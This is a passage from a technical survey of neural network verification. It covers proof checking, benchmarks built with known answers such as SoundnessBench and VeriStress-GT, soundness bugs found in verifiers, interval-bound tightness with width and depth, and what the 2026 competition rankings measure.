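Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the rule is a compromise. ONNX Runtime also uses floating-point numbers, so its output can fall on the other side of a threshold from the real-valued result. A tool that correctly proves a property of the real-valued network could then lose 150 points to a counterexample that exists only because of rounding. Using a single software version makes such a result reproducible, but another implementation might give a different one.

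### Proofs that another program can check

A verifier can avoid the need for trust by producing a proof with each "safe" verdict. For a ReLU network, the proof can list the cases the verifier considered and show that each one leads to a contradiction. To prove that the |x| network never reaches y ≥ 1.5 on [−1, 1], two cases are enough:

- If x ≥ 0, then y = x. The constraints x ≤ 1 and x ≥ 1.5 add up to 0 ≥ 0.5, which is false.
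- If x ≤ 0, then y = −x. The constraints −x ≤ 1 and −x ≥ 1.5 lead to the same contradiction.

In larger networks, each contradiction may combine many constraints, each multiplied by some number. The proof records these numbers, and a small independent program can repeat the additions in exact arithmetic and confirm that the cases cover the whole input set, without relying on the solver's correctness. An "infeasible" result from Gurobi with no proof attached, as in the 2023 case, would not pass this check.

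Such proofs can be exponentially long, and they don't cover rounding in the deployed network. Zhou and colleagues add that proof production works only with the verifier it was built for and can't be used to test most other tools. Ladner and colleagues describe mandatory proofs for "safe" verdicts as a longer-term goal for the competition.

Researchers can also check a verifier's method once instead of checking every verdict. *ConstraintFlow* (2024) provides a language for writing the rules a verifier uses to compute bounds. Its developers tested the approach by introducing random errors into existing rules, such as replacing a plus with a minus or a lower bound with an upper one. Their program detected unsoundness for every type of network operation. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (2025) proves that if a rule passes this kind of check, it is sound for every network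 up to a chosen size. A failed check produces a small network on which the rule is unsound. Neither result would have prevented the 2023 error, which came from an external solver rather than a rule for computing bounds.

### Agreement between exact tools

When two verifiers disagree, running the network once usually shows which one made an error. *DelBugV* (Elsaleh and Katz, 2023) describes the procedure, which is to run the network on the counterexample that one of the tools must have supplied. If the output really is unsafe, the tool that answered "safe" is wrong. Otherwise, the tool that supplied the counterexample is wrong, although some other input might still violate the property.

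Their program then shrinks the network step by step as long as the two tools still disagree, which makes the bug easier to find. They applied it to four verifiers that had apparently given wrong results in the 2021 competition, and it reduced the networks by 96.8% on average. Two of the four, NNV and nnenum, use star sets, so it appears that a verifier can give wrong results even when its method is exact in theory.

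Agreement between tools is weaker evidence than a proof, and its strength depends on how independent the tools are. In 2026, α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck agreed on all 186 ACAS Xu instances. The 47 violations have counterexamples that anyone can check, but the 139 "safe" verdicts rest on the tools' agreement. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck can both call Gurobi, so a fault in that solver could affect both. No Gurobi licence is listed for PyRAT, which makes its agreement more informative. Its developers also claim that it correctly accounts for floating-point rounding, but only when it runs on an ordinary processor.

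Reluplex confirmed the 17 exact star results from 2019, but Jia and Rinard cite reports that it sometimes gave wrong answers on large benchmarks. The confirmation is still good evidence, because two programs with such different designs are unlikely to make the same 17 mistakes.

### Containment tests

A more direct test is to check that every sampled output lies in the exact reachable set and that every piece of the exact set lies in the over-approximation. ACT, a verifier from the University of New South Wales, does part of this by checking whether sampled runs stay within its computed bounds.

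Checking whole pieces takes more computation, but it is feasible for small networks. If linear inequalities describe the over-approximation, a program can maximise the left-hand side of each inequality over each star and compare the maximum with the right-hand side. For an exact set of 421 stars and a box in five dimensions, which has ten faces, that means 4,210 small linear programs. The comparison needs a tolerance larger than the rounding error but much smaller than the excess being measured.

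A failed test also helps to locate the error. If a sampled output lies outside the exact set, the exact computation has probably missed part of the set or analysed a different network. This check exposes the error in the range that Tran, Musau and colleagues published for their small example. If part of a star lies outside the over-approximation, either set could be wrong. To find out which, a program can use the star to recover an input that should give the disputed output, then run the network on it. If the network produces that output, the over-approximation is unsound.

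Passing the test with samples is only weak evidence that an over-approximation is correct. If it leaves out only the outputs from one millionth of the input set, 10,000 random samples have about a 99% chance of missing the error. A directed search for extreme outputs is more likely to find it.

A volume ratio below 1, a width smaller than the exact width, a certified radius larger than the exact radius, or a proof of a violated property means that the verifier, the reference or the comparison between them is wrong, unless the difference is within rounding error. This applies only to exact references, not to boxes around sampled outputs.

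A plausible size ratio does not rule out an error. If the exact set is [0, 1] and a verifier returns [0.2, 2], the length ratio is 1.8, which looks like ordinary conservativeness, but the verifier's set leaves out every output below 0.2. A comparison should therefore check that the verifier's set contains the exact set before it reports any measure of excess, because an unsound verifier can appear tighter by leaving out outputs that the network produces.

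## Test problems built with a known answer

Researchers can also choose the verdict first and build a network to match it. They then know the correct answer before any verifier runs, even if the network is too large for exact analysis.

Violated properties test soundness, because a verifier that answers "safe" on one is wrong. Safe properties expose conservativeness, because a verifier that fails to prove one has raised a false alarm or run out of time. A benchmark needs both kinds, because a program could avoid errors on violated properties by always answering "unknown" and get a perfect score on safe ones by always answering "safe".

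### Planting counterexamples that attacks miss

Most verifiers begin with an adversarial attack. If the attack finds a counterexample, the verifier never runs the code that constructs proofs, so the test problem can't reveal a bug in that code. Zhou and colleagues therefore trained the networks in SoundnessBench to have counterexamples that standard attacks miss.

The training data are random points with 10, 25 or 75 inputs, and each point is randomly assigned one of two labels. Each input may change by at most δ, which is 0.2 or 0.5. For every network, ten points receive a planted counterexample and ten do not. A planted counterexample changes every input by at least 98% of δ, which puts it near a corner of the box of allowed changes.

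Training minimises the sum of two losses:

- **Counterexample loss.** This pushes the network to choose the wrong label at the planted input. It aims for a lead of only 0.01 over the correct label, because a large lead makes the counterexample easier for attacks to find.
- **Adversarial loss.** In each round of training, PGD searches every box for inputs that the network is likely to get wrong. The loss then penalises errors on those inputs.

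The two objectives conflict, and correcting the network at one input can break it at another. Zhou and colleagues therefore train on all the inputs that PGD found in the last 300 rounds. In a test on one architecture, training on only the newest inputs produced no hidden counterexamples. With the 300-round window, an average of 5.8 to 10 out of every 10 planted counterexamples stayed hidden. With an ordinary classification loss instead of the one with the 0.01 target, the average was at most 1.2.

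After training, the networks misclassified all 260 planted inputs. Zhou and colleagues then searched the boxes with stronger attacks, including PGD with 1,000 random starts and 5,000 steps, and discarded the cases where an attack succeeded. This left 206 hidden counterexamples in a benchmark of 26 networks. In two networks they examined more closely, moving a planted input by an average of 0.00026 in one and 0.00073 in the other was enough to restore the correct label. The boxes are 1 and 0.4 wide, so these errors are easy to miss.

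### Bugs in three verifiers

α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou gave false "safe" verdicts in the tests. For α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, the errors occurred on two networks with average pooling, which replaces each small window of an image with its mean. The two networks have ten hidden counterexamples between them. When splitting on neurons, both verifiers returned "safe" for all ten properties. When splitting the input set instead, α,β-CROWN gave seven false verdicts and NeuralSAT gave four.

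Both verifiers used auto_LiRPA, a library that computes bounds. Its code treated every pooling window as moving by its own width, so it returned wrong bounds when a window moved by a different distance. Until the library's developers fixed this bug, both verifiers could produce the same false proof for a network with such a window.

Marabou wrongly called all ten properties of a tanh network safe, as well as 19 of 20 properties of two vision transformers. The 19 vision-transformer proofs are certain to be false because this benchmark has known answers, unlike the vision-transformer benchmark in the 2023 competition. Marabou's developers suspect a problem in how it interacts with Gurobi's quadratic-programming engine, but the exact cause is unknown. The 2024 version of Marabou gave no false verdicts, though it doesn't support vision transformers.

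A slow or conservative verifier can pass these tests and still be unsound. Zhou and colleagues checked this by adding deliberate errors to α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT. One error shrank the input box and the bounds in later layers. Shrinking the box by 3% excludes the planted counterexample, but on the four networks they tested, neither verifier gave a false verdict until the reduction reached 26% to 50%, probably because the verifiers couldn't prove even the smaller problem within the 100-second limit.

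The 2025 competition included a version of SoundnessBench with only fully connected, convolutional and ReLU layers. This version left out the average pooling, tanh and transformer components that had exposed the bugs. Zhou and colleagues had found no false "safe" verdicts on their networks built only from the layers it kept.

The published description also states that every instance is violated, so a developer could stop a verifier from answering "safe" on this benchmark. To prevent this, the original benchmark includes 260 problems without planted counterexamples.

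Kaulen and colleagues report 62 penalties in the main track when the organisers checked counterexamples without a tolerance. Of these, 61 came from other benchmarks, so at most one came from SoundnessBench. This is weak evidence of soundness, because a false "safe" verdict was penalised only if another tool found a counterexample. The organisers planned to explore using known answers as ground truth in future competitions.

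### Safe properties that follow from the construction

*Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) presents VeriStress-GT, a framework with nine methods for building robust classifiers. Each method has settings that make robustness harder to prove without changing the answer.

The exact-radius construction starts with a ReLU network small enough for MILP to find its exact radius δ*. The network is robust for every δ below δ*, so a test problem with δ = 0.999δ* is safe by a very small margin. If the MILP solver's value of δ* were more than about 0.1% too high, the problem could be unsafe.

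Another construction uses pairs of neurons of which at least one is always active. Their inputs are

γ + w·(x − x_0) and γ − w·(x − x_0),

where x_0 is the centre of the input box and γ is positive. The two values add up to 2γ, so the larger one is always at least γ. With one input, w = 1 and x_0 = 0, the larger value is γ + |x|, which is the |x| network's output raised by γ. The correct label's score is the smallest such value over all pairs, and every wrong label scores 0. The worst-case margin is therefore exactly γ, and it occurs at x_0.

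On the input set [−1, 1], both neurons are unstable if γ is below 1. Interval analysis allows both outputs to be 0 at once, so its lower bound on the margin is at most 0. The triangle relaxation rules this out by requiring each neuron's output to be at least as large as its input, so the two outputs sum to at least 2γ.

But the triangle relaxation can lose precision when the network takes the minimum over several pairs, as it did with the maximum of two numbers. If the values for two pairs vary independently between γ and γ + 1, the relaxation's lower bound on the smaller value is γ − 0.5 instead of γ. The proof therefore fails if γ is 0.5 or less.

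The paired-bias construction uses two neurons that receive the same value s but have different biases, b > c. ReLU never decreases, so

max(0, s + b) − max(0, s + c) ≥ 0

for every s. The correct label's score is a positive constant Γ plus the average of many such differences, and the other labels score 0. The margin is therefore at least Γ.

For example, let s range over [−1, 1], with b = 0.5 and c = −0.5. The exact difference ranges over [0, 1]. Interval analysis gives the two neurons the ranges [0, 1.5] and [0, 0.5], so its lower bound on the difference is −0.5. The triangle gives a lower bound of −0.125, at s = −0.5. With Γ = 0.1, neither method can prove that this single pair has a positive margin. With Γ = 0.2, only the triangle can.

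After one split on the neuron with bias b, the triangle relaxation gives the exact lower bound of 0. If that neuron is inactive, so is the other, and the difference is 0. If it is active, s is at least −0.5 and the relaxation gives a lower bound of 2(s + 0.5)/3, which is never negative. With many pairs, a verifier may have to split on many neurons.

### How five verifiers performed

Troxell and colleagues tested five verifiers on 225 problems, with a limit of 600 seconds each. The table shows how many problems each verifier proved safe. A dash means the verifier doesn't support the network.

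| Construction | Problems | α,β-CROWN | Marabou | NeuralSAT | PyRAT | nnenum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs with one neuron always active | 14 | 13 | 2 | 6 | 14 | – |
| Exact radius | 31 | 19 | 19 | 27 | 19 | 24 |
| Worst case at a corner of the box | 22 | 19 | 12 | 19 | 19 | – |
| Paired biases | 46 | 36 | 34 | 35 | 36 | 31 |
| Constant output on the box | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | – |
| Layers that shrink input changes | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
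| Linear attention | 18 | 18 | – | 18 | – | – |
| Softmax attention | 17 | 17 | – | 17 | 17 | – |
| Polynomial network | 22 | 16 | – | 11 | 0 | – |
| Total | 225 | 193 | 122 | 188 | 160 | 105 |

The last figure for nnenum is the sum of its column, but the paper's own table of totals gives 102.

Unsupported networks account for much of the difference in the totals. On the 168 problems without attention or polynomials, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each solved 142 and PyRAT solved 143.

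Two of the constructions are so easy that they don't reveal differences between the verifiers. In the constant-output networks, the opening layers map the whole input box to a single point. The neurons that do this are inactive throughout the box, so even interval analysis gets the exact output. Every verifier also solved all 50 problems in which the network's layers shrink input changes.

The solve counts depend on both tightness and speed. All five verifiers can split a problem into cases, so a verifier may fail to solve a problem because it needed too many cases or was slow to process each one. The tests also ran on a 32-core CPU server, whereas α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT used graphics processors in the 2025 competition. To measure the relaxation alone, researchers would have to turn off splitting and compare the resulting bounds.

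Six of the 22 polynomial problems have no proven answer. Troxell and colleagues place the input close to the boundary between the two labels, then search the box from 50 random starting points for a place where the boundary enters it. They keep the problem if the search finds none, but the search can miss a crossing. α,β-CROWN proved 16 of the problems safe, including all 11 that NeuralSAT proved. A verifier's failure on the other six may not be a false alarm.

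### False verdicts in both directions

Three verifiers reported violations among the 225 problems: Marabou five times, NeuralSAT twice and nnenum once. Troxell and colleagues attribute many of these verdicts to numerical tolerances, and note that setting δ to 0.999δ* caused several verifiers to report a violation. Running the network on each claimed counterexample would help show whether the verifier was wrong or the solver had overestimated δ*.

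They also built violated problems by setting δ above δ*, which exposed false "safe" verdicts from another verifier, unnamed in the paper. A robustness check has one case for each wrong label, but the verifier's preliminary MILP check returned the result for only the last one. For example, if label 2 could overtake the correct label but the last label checked, label 5, could not, the verifier could return "safe". The developers have fixed the error.

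Troxell and colleagues cite the competition as another reason to use known answers. They write that it uses a majority vote to settle disagreements caused by numerical tolerances. The rules described by Kaulen and colleagues and by Ladner and colleagues don't support this. Under those rules, checking the counterexample settles such disagreements, and participants vote only on which benchmarks to include in the main track.

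The 2025 results on the CIFAR-100 benchmark show how much this differs from a vote. NNV reported 190 of 200 properties as safe. α,β-CROWN received credit for 29 violations, and NeuralSAT and PyRAT for 25 each, so the results of each of the three contradicted NNV's on at least 15 properties. NNV still had the highest score and no penalties when the organisers checked counterexamples without a tolerance. With a tolerance of 10^−6, it had 19 penalties across the main track.

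### The interval-gap score and the difficulty profile

VeriStress-GT also describes each problem with a "difficulty profile" of five numbers:

- the smallest margin found among sampled inputs,
- the interval-gap score,
- the share of neurons that interval analysis considers unstable,
- the logarithm of the number of distinct gradients among the samples, after rounding, which indicates how many different linear pieces the margin has,
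- the effective number of inputs that influence the margin.

If M is the smallest sampled margin and L is the lower bound from interval analysis, the interval-gap score is

G = (M − L)/(|M| + η),

where η is a small constant that prevents division by zero. For the single pair of neurons with Γ = 0.1, M is 0.1 and L is −0.4, so G is about 5. With Γ = 1, L is 0.5 and G is about 0.5. The excess is 0.5 in both cases, but the score is ten times as high when the margin is small. A high score can therefore mean a loose bound, a small margin or both.

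The sampled minimum can be higher than the true one, which can make the score too high or too low. If the lowest margin sampled in the first example had been 0.2, the measured excess would rise from 0.5 to 0.6, but G would fall from 5 to 3. The score measures how difficult a problem is for interval analysis, a simple method, rather than for the verifier under test.

Troxell and colleagues use the profile to suggest why verifiers time out. On a benchmark of 90 problems with fully connected MNIST networks, the last 16 problems have interval-gap scores of at least 200,000, far above the rest. They conclude that loose interval bounds are probably the main obstacle for these 16. In oval21, a benchmark of convolutional networks, seven consecutive problems have margins that depend on more than 1,000 inputs by the profile's measure, and at most two verifiers solved each of them. These associations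 don't establish what caused any particular timeout.

### Logical formulas as verification problems

SAT ReLU, another benchmark in the 2025 competition, has 100 networks that each represent a random logical formula. Each clause in a formula requires at least one of three conditions to hold. Half of the formulas have a solution, so the property is violated, and half have none, so the property is safe.

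The inputs range over [0, 1], but only 0 (false) and 1 (true) are meaningful. One way to exclude the values in between is to require x − max(0, 2x − 1) to be zero for every input x, because this expression is zero at 0 and 1 and positive between them. Another neuron can check the clause "a or b or not c" by computing max(0, 1 − a − b − (1 − c)), which is 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it holds.

With this encoding, the triangle relaxation can't prove any of the safe properties without splitting. It allows max(0, 2x − 1) to be as large as x, so the expression that should exclude fractions can be zero for every x. If all inputs are 0.5, the three conditions in each clause add up to 1.5 and every clause appears to hold, so the relaxation allows a false solution to every formula.

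NeuralSAT, CORA and α,β-CROWN decided all 100 problems correctly. PyRAT found all 50 violations but proved only nine of the 50 safe properties. NNV found 16 violations and proved two safe properties. SobolBox found ten violations, proved no safe properties and received 33 penalties. PyRAT would have scored the same as the three best tools on a benchmark with only violated properties.

### Whether the results apply to trained networks

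Built networks can be much more regular in structure than trained ones. This has little effect on tests of soundness, because a false proof is an error on any network, and the average-pooling bug could have affected any network with an average-pooling layer. Measurements of conservativeness are more affected, because a construction can produce many more unstable neurons, or stronger links between them, than training normally would.

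The results of Troxell and colleagues suggest that solve counts on built problems don't transfer well to trained networks. On the 168 built problems without attention or polynomials, PyRAT solved slightly more than α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, and 21 more than Marabou. But on the trained networks in oval21, PyRAT solved only eight of 30 problems, while Marabou solved 20. PyRAT did solve the most problems on the MNIST networks, with 47 of 90.

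Some constructions let us calculate how conservative a verifier is, which a verdict alone does not show. In the pairs with one neuron always active, the exact worst-case margin is γ, so subtracting a verifier's lower bound from γ gives the gap. In the constant-output networks, the exact reachable set is a single point, so any width in the verifier's set is excess. The exact-radius problems can also bound the ratio of certified to exact radius. If a verifier succeeds at every tested value up to 0.9δ* but fails at 0.99δ*, its certified radius is between 90% and 99% of the exact one.

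Relusplitter, a tool that also supplied a benchmark for the 2025 competition, rewrites a trained network so that more neurons are unstable but the function stays the same. For example, a neuron that is always active outputs its input v, which equals t + max(0, v − t) − max(0, t − v) for any constant t. The two max terms become new neurons, and both are unstable if t lies inside the range of v.

The rewritten network has the same verdict as the original, which is useful only if that verdict is already known. It also has the same exact reachable set, so if a verifier computes a wider set after the rewrite, the added width is all excess. Researchers can measure this increase even on networks too large for exact analysis, but it doesn't show how much excess the verifier's set had before the rewrite.

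## Whether tightness on small networks predicts results on large ones

Tran and colleagues conjectured in 2019 that a method already loose on small networks would be much looser on large ones. Testing this directly requires comparing an over-approximation with the exact set on networks of increasing size. Exact analysis does not finish at the sizes that matter most, so much of the evidence has to come from theory and from verifiers' verdicts on larger networks.

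### The cases where exact analysis finishes

Exact analysis takes longer as the number of unstable neurons grows, so the cases that finish tend to have few of them. In the 2019 test on MNIST, it finished on only the smallest of five networks. When an exact method times out, its running time is censored, meaning that we know only that it exceeds the limit. The ratio of certified to exact radius is then missing, although an attack can still give a lower bound on it. An average that leaves out these cases is accurate only if the verifier is as tight on them, on average, as on the cases that finished.

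Verifiers' over-approximations are probably looser on large networks, because each unstable neuron adds a relaxation. This shouldn't be assumed, though, because the number of pieces in the exact set predicted looseness poorly in the ACAS Xu results.

Researchers could estimate the direction of the bias by grouping the finished cases by running time. If the average ratio were 0.9 for cases that finish within a minute, 0.8 for those that take up to an hour and 0.7 for those that take up to a day, the unfinished cases would probably be looser still. Running a random sample of the unfinished cases with a much longer time limit would test this.

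Attacks can limit the possible error. If the exact method finishes on 60 of 100 images with an average ratio of 0.8, and attacks show that the ratio is at least 0.3 on each of the other 40, the average over all 100 lies between 0.6 and 0.88.

Verdicts have the same problem. Ladner and colleagues report results for six image classifiers, each tested on 10,000 images using α,β-CROWN with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The true share of robust images must lie between the proved share and the proved share plus the timeouts, and the last column gives this range.

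| Data and permitted change | Width | Proved robust | Timed out | Possible share of robust images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 66.04% | 6.58% | 66.04% to 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 60.28% | 14.33% | 60.28% to 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 35.49% | 1.34% | 35.49% to 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 34.60% | 1.32% | 34.60% to 35.92% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 27.81% | 2.36% | 27.81% to 30.17% |
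| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 28.35% | 4.01% | 28.35% to 32.36% |

At 2/255, the share of inputs proved robust is almost six percentage points higher for the standard CIFAR-10 network than for the wide one. The wide network could still be more robust, because it has more than twice as many timeouts, which leave robustness undecided. At 8/255, the two networks have about the same number of timeouts, so width alone does not determine how many inputs are left undecided.

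Benchmarks can also select in the opposite direction, toward harder cases. The competition's CIFAR-100 benchmark excludes images that plain CROWN can verify, which makes single-pass bounds look weaker than they would on random images. The benchmark built from the six networks above takes 30% of its 60 properties from cases where α,β-CROWN timed out, although these made up 5% of the original 60,000 cases. A verifier that decided exactly the same cases as α,β-CROWN would score 70% on the benchmark and 95% on the full set.

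### How interval bounds change with width and depth

In *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023) studied how the looseness of interval analysis depends on network size. They measured propagation tightness, which is the width of the smallest box around the exact set divided by the width of the box that interval analysis computes. It is 1 if the two boxes are equal and close to 0 if the computed box is far too wide. The |x| network on [−1, 1] has a tightness of 0.5 because its interval result is twice as long as the exact range.

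Their theory begins with networks that have no activation functions. Suppose such a network copies x into two neurons and outputs the first minus half the second, which is x/2. On [−1, 1], the exact range is [−0.5, 0.5]. Interval analysis treats the two neurons as independent and returns [−1.5, 1.5], so the tightness is a third. For weight matrices W_1 and W_2 and an input box of half-width ε in every dimension, the smallest box containing the outputs has half-widths |W_2W_1|ε, and the interval box has half-widths |W_2||W_1|ε. Terms of opposite sign can cancel in W_2W_1, but not in |W_2||W_1|, where every term is nonnegative.

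With random weights, this cancellation matters more as the hidden layer gets wider. A sum of d terms with random signs grows in proportion to √d, while the sum of their absolute values grows in proportion to d. Mao and colleagues prove that, for normally distributed weights and d hidden neurons, the ratio of the expected widths is

√π · Γ((d + 1)/2) / (d · Γ(d/2)),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-whole numbers. This is about 1.25/√d, so a layer four times as wide halves the tightness. At 500 neurons the tightness is 0.056. For a wide two-layer ReLU network, it is about √2 times as high.

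Depth has a stronger effect. With L weight matrices, the tightness is at most the value for the narrowest hidden layer raised to the power ⌊L/2⌋. A linear network with the shape of ACAS Xu has seven weight matrices and hidden layers of 50 neurons. The value for a 50-neuron layer is 0.176, so the network's tightness is at most 0.176³, or about 0.0055, and the interval box is at least 180 times too wide. With 500 neurons per layer, it is at least 5,700 times too wide.

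The conjecture is therefore correct for interval analysis of untrained networks. But the excess grows there only because interval analysis loses the dependence between neurons. Star sets, zonotopes and DeepPoly keep linear relations, so they give exact bounds for a linear network of any size. Their excess on ReLU networks comes from unstable neurons, so the theorem can't be used to predict how quickly it grows.

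Finding the smallest box is intractable for large ReLU networks, so Mao and colleagues measure local tightness, the limit of the ratio as the input box shrinks to a point. In a small enough box, usually no neurons are unstable. Around x = 0.5, for example, the |x| network outputs x and its local tightness is 1, even though its tightness on [−1, 1] is 0.5. Mao and colleagues compared local tightness with the true tightness, computed by MILP, on a small convolutional MNIST network. The average error was below 0.5% for pixel changes up to 0.05 and reached 2.2% at 0.1. This supports using local tightness on that network, but the check required a network small enough for MILP.

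Training networks to have good interval bounds changes the pattern. Mao and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks of 3 to 13 layers this way and found that tightness fell as depth increased to seven layers, then rose again. When they instead widened a seven-layer network from half to 16 times the usual width, tightness fell gradually. Bounds were tighter in the deepest networks than in the seven-layer one, but interval analysis could certify the largest share of training images at seven layers.

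The √n looseness from enclosing a ball in a box also affects a verifier's linear bounds. *SDP-CROWN* (2025) shows that, for n neurons whose inputs fill a ball centred on zero, the constant term in these bounds can be up to √n times as large as necessary. This is a worst case for a single layer, so it does not predict how much a verifier will overestimate a trained network's reachable set.

### How training can make a loose method look tight

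Certified training computes a bound on the worst-case loss for each training image and adjusts the weights to reduce that bound. When the bound comes from interval analysis, training favours weights on which interval analysis is accurate. In the small linear example, replacing the weight −0.5 with +0.5 changes the output to 1.5x, so the exact range and the interval result are both [−1.5, 1.5] and the tightness rises from a third to 1.

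Two linear layers have a tightness of 1 on every box if and only if all paths from a given input to a given output contribute with the same sign, for every such pair. If no weight is zero and the two layers together map 10 inputs to 10 outputs, this condition means that only 19 of the 100 signs in the combined matrix can be chosen freely.

Mao and colleagues measured the effect on a four-layer CIFAR-10 network, using the same architecture for every training method.

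| Training method | Use of interval analysis | Tightness at 2/255 | Ordinary accuracy at 2/255 | Certified accuracy at 2/255 | Tightness at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | none | 0.001 | 81.2% | not given | 0.007 |
| COLT | none | 0.009 | 78.4% | 60.7% | 0.057 |
| IBP-R | weak penalty | 0.033 | 78.2% | 62.0% | 0.124 |
| SABR | on a small part of each box | 0.182 | 75.6% | 57.7% | 0.950 |
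| IBP | on the whole box | 0.803 | 63.0% | 51.3% | 0.977 |

At 2/255, the interval box is roughly a thousand times too wide on the network trained against PGD attacks and only 1.25 times too wide on the one trained with interval bounds (IBP). The verifier and the architecture are the same, so training accounts for the whole difference. Someone who tested interval analysis on a small PGD-trained network and a large IBP-trained one could mistakenly conclude that it gets tighter as networks grow.

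Networks trained this way are also poor tests for comparing verifiers. At a tightness of 0.977, the interval box is only about 2% too wide, so a more precise method has almost no excess left to remove.

Tighter interval bounds did not always mean more certified images. At 2/255, IBP-R has the highest certified accuracy in the table but a tightness of only 0.033. The certified accuracies come from verifiers more precise than interval analysis, and some of the figures are taken from earlier papers.

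A comparison of verifiers should state the training method, the size of the input perturbations used in training and the weight of the certified loss, because the method alone does not determine how tight the bounds are. SABR, for example, has a setting for the size of the region it passes through interval analysis, and Mao and colleagues found that this size largely determines the resulting tightness. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) searched over many such settings and compared methods across the whole trade-off between ordinary and certified accuracy. They found that many published configurations were poorly tuned and that recent progress was smaller than earlier papers had suggested.

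The effect also occurs in methods other than interval analysis. Chiu and colleagues explain that SDP-CROWN gives tight results on networks trained to limit how fast their outputs can change, but can be much looser on others. If the true set is a narrow, tilted ellipsoid, its axis-aligned enclosure overestimates its width in the narrow direction by a factor that depends on the weights and can be arbitrarily large.

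The CORA benchmark in the 2026 competition uses one architecture, with seven layers of 250 neurons, trained on three datasets with three methods (ordinary, interval-based and set-based training). Researchers can therefore compare training methods while keeping the hidden layers the same size. Repeating this with several widths and depths would test the 2019 conjecture better than comparing unrelated small and large networks.

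### Why a looser bound can prove more properties

A verifier that uses branch and bound can make up for a loose bound by splitting the problem into parts. *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (2021) notes that the bound for each part is at least as tight as the bound for the problem that was split.

For the |x| network, the triangle relaxation proves in one pass that the output stays below 1.5. Interval analysis gives [0, 2], which is too loose to prove this. But if the verifier splits the input set at zero, interval analysis gives [0, 1] on each half, which proves the bound. The two interval calculations take a few additions, while the triangle relaxation may require a linear program, so interval analysis can finish first despite its looser bounds.

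The total time is roughly the number of subproblems multiplied by the time for each. A bound that takes 100 times as long to compute therefore saves time only if it reduces the number of subproblems by a factor of more than 100. If every split doubles the number of subproblems, the slower bound has to eliminate about seven levels of splitting. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) treats the number of subproblems as a good approximation of the total time when choosing how to split. That works for comparing splitting rules that use the same bound, but not for comparing a fast bound with a slow one.

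The best balance between tightness and speed can change with network size. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) found that tight bounds from linear programs were often worth computing on small networks, because they greatly reduced splitting even though each subproblem took longer. On larger networks, solving a linear program for every neuron takes too long. *Fast and Complete* (2020) replaced these programs with quicker bounds that a verifier can compute for many subproblems in parallel. A method can therefore be tighter than another at every size and still prove fewer properties on large networks in the same time.

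*Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection* (2025) measured the trade-off between tightness and time on an MNIST network with five layers of 100 neurons. Its method encodes some ReLUs exactly in a MILP and relaxes the others. For one image, encoding 17 neurons exactly reduced the uncertainty in the bound from 1.76 to 1.20 (32%), but took 11 times as long as relaxing all of them. The reduction from each added neuron shrank from 0.058 for the first to 0.021 for the seventeenth. A full MILP would be exact if it finished, but it timed out, and encoding a limited number of neurons gave a much better balance of time and accuracy.

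Other comparisons favour the tighter bound. Shmuel and Katz found that partial multi-neuron bounds helped Marabou solve more queries in less time. Chiu and colleagues report that their advantage in verified accuracy grew from 17–57.5% to 27–63.5% when they added branch and bound, so splitting doesn't necessarily make a tighter bound redundant. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) tightens the bounds of each subproblem without creating more subproblems, by reusing linear constraints that the verifier has already found.

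*Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) argues that a claim about the value of tight relaxations should include the time and memory they require. An informative experiment would change only the bounding method, keep the hardware, splitting rule and initial attack fixed, and report how many properties each version proves at several time limits. The splitting rule must stay fixed because it also affects how quickly a verifier finishes, as *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* emphasises.

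### What the 2026 competition rankings measure

The competition changes all of these at once. The table gives results for eight of the 13 tools on the regular track, which had 24 benchmarks and 3,373 properties.

| Place | Tool | Score | Properties decided | Proved safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1,982 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 1,947 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 1,586 |
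| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 1,639 |
| 5 | NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,991 | 1,028 |
| 7 | Bright | 1,000.5 | 2,048 | 1,026 |
| 8 | n2v | 984.5 | 1,677 | 632 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 544 |

Ladner and colleagues conclude that the best tools combine linear bounds computed on GPUs with branch and bound. SuperSimple comes closest to testing those bounds without branch and bound. It runs an attack, then tries CROWN and α-CROWN, and returns "unknown" if both fail. It computes its bounds with auto_LiRPA, the library that α,β-CROWN also uses.

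SuperSimple found 85% as many violations as α,β-CROWN but proved only 27% as many properties safe. Splitting probably explains much, but not all, of the difference. SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor and entered 17 benchmarks, while α,β-CROWN entered 24. α,β-CROWN, the winner, also uses MILP on smaller networks and cutting planes, which are extra constraints that tighten the relaxation. Some benchmarks had already excluded the properties that CROWN can prove.

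The scoring system also affects the tools' ranking. The best tool on each benchmark receives 100 points and the others receive a proportion of that, so a benchmark with 12 properties counts as much as one with 1,080. Bright decided more properties than NNV but finished two places lower because it entered only 11 benchmarks, while NNV entered 19.

The number of properties a verifier proves can depend heavily on its software. n2v is a new Python version of NNV, and both use star sets and zonotopes, yet NNV proved 1,028 properties safe and n2v proved 632. The comparison isn't exact, because their search procedures differ and both tools also include a method that gives only probabilistic guarantees. The difference doesn't measure how conservative star sets are.

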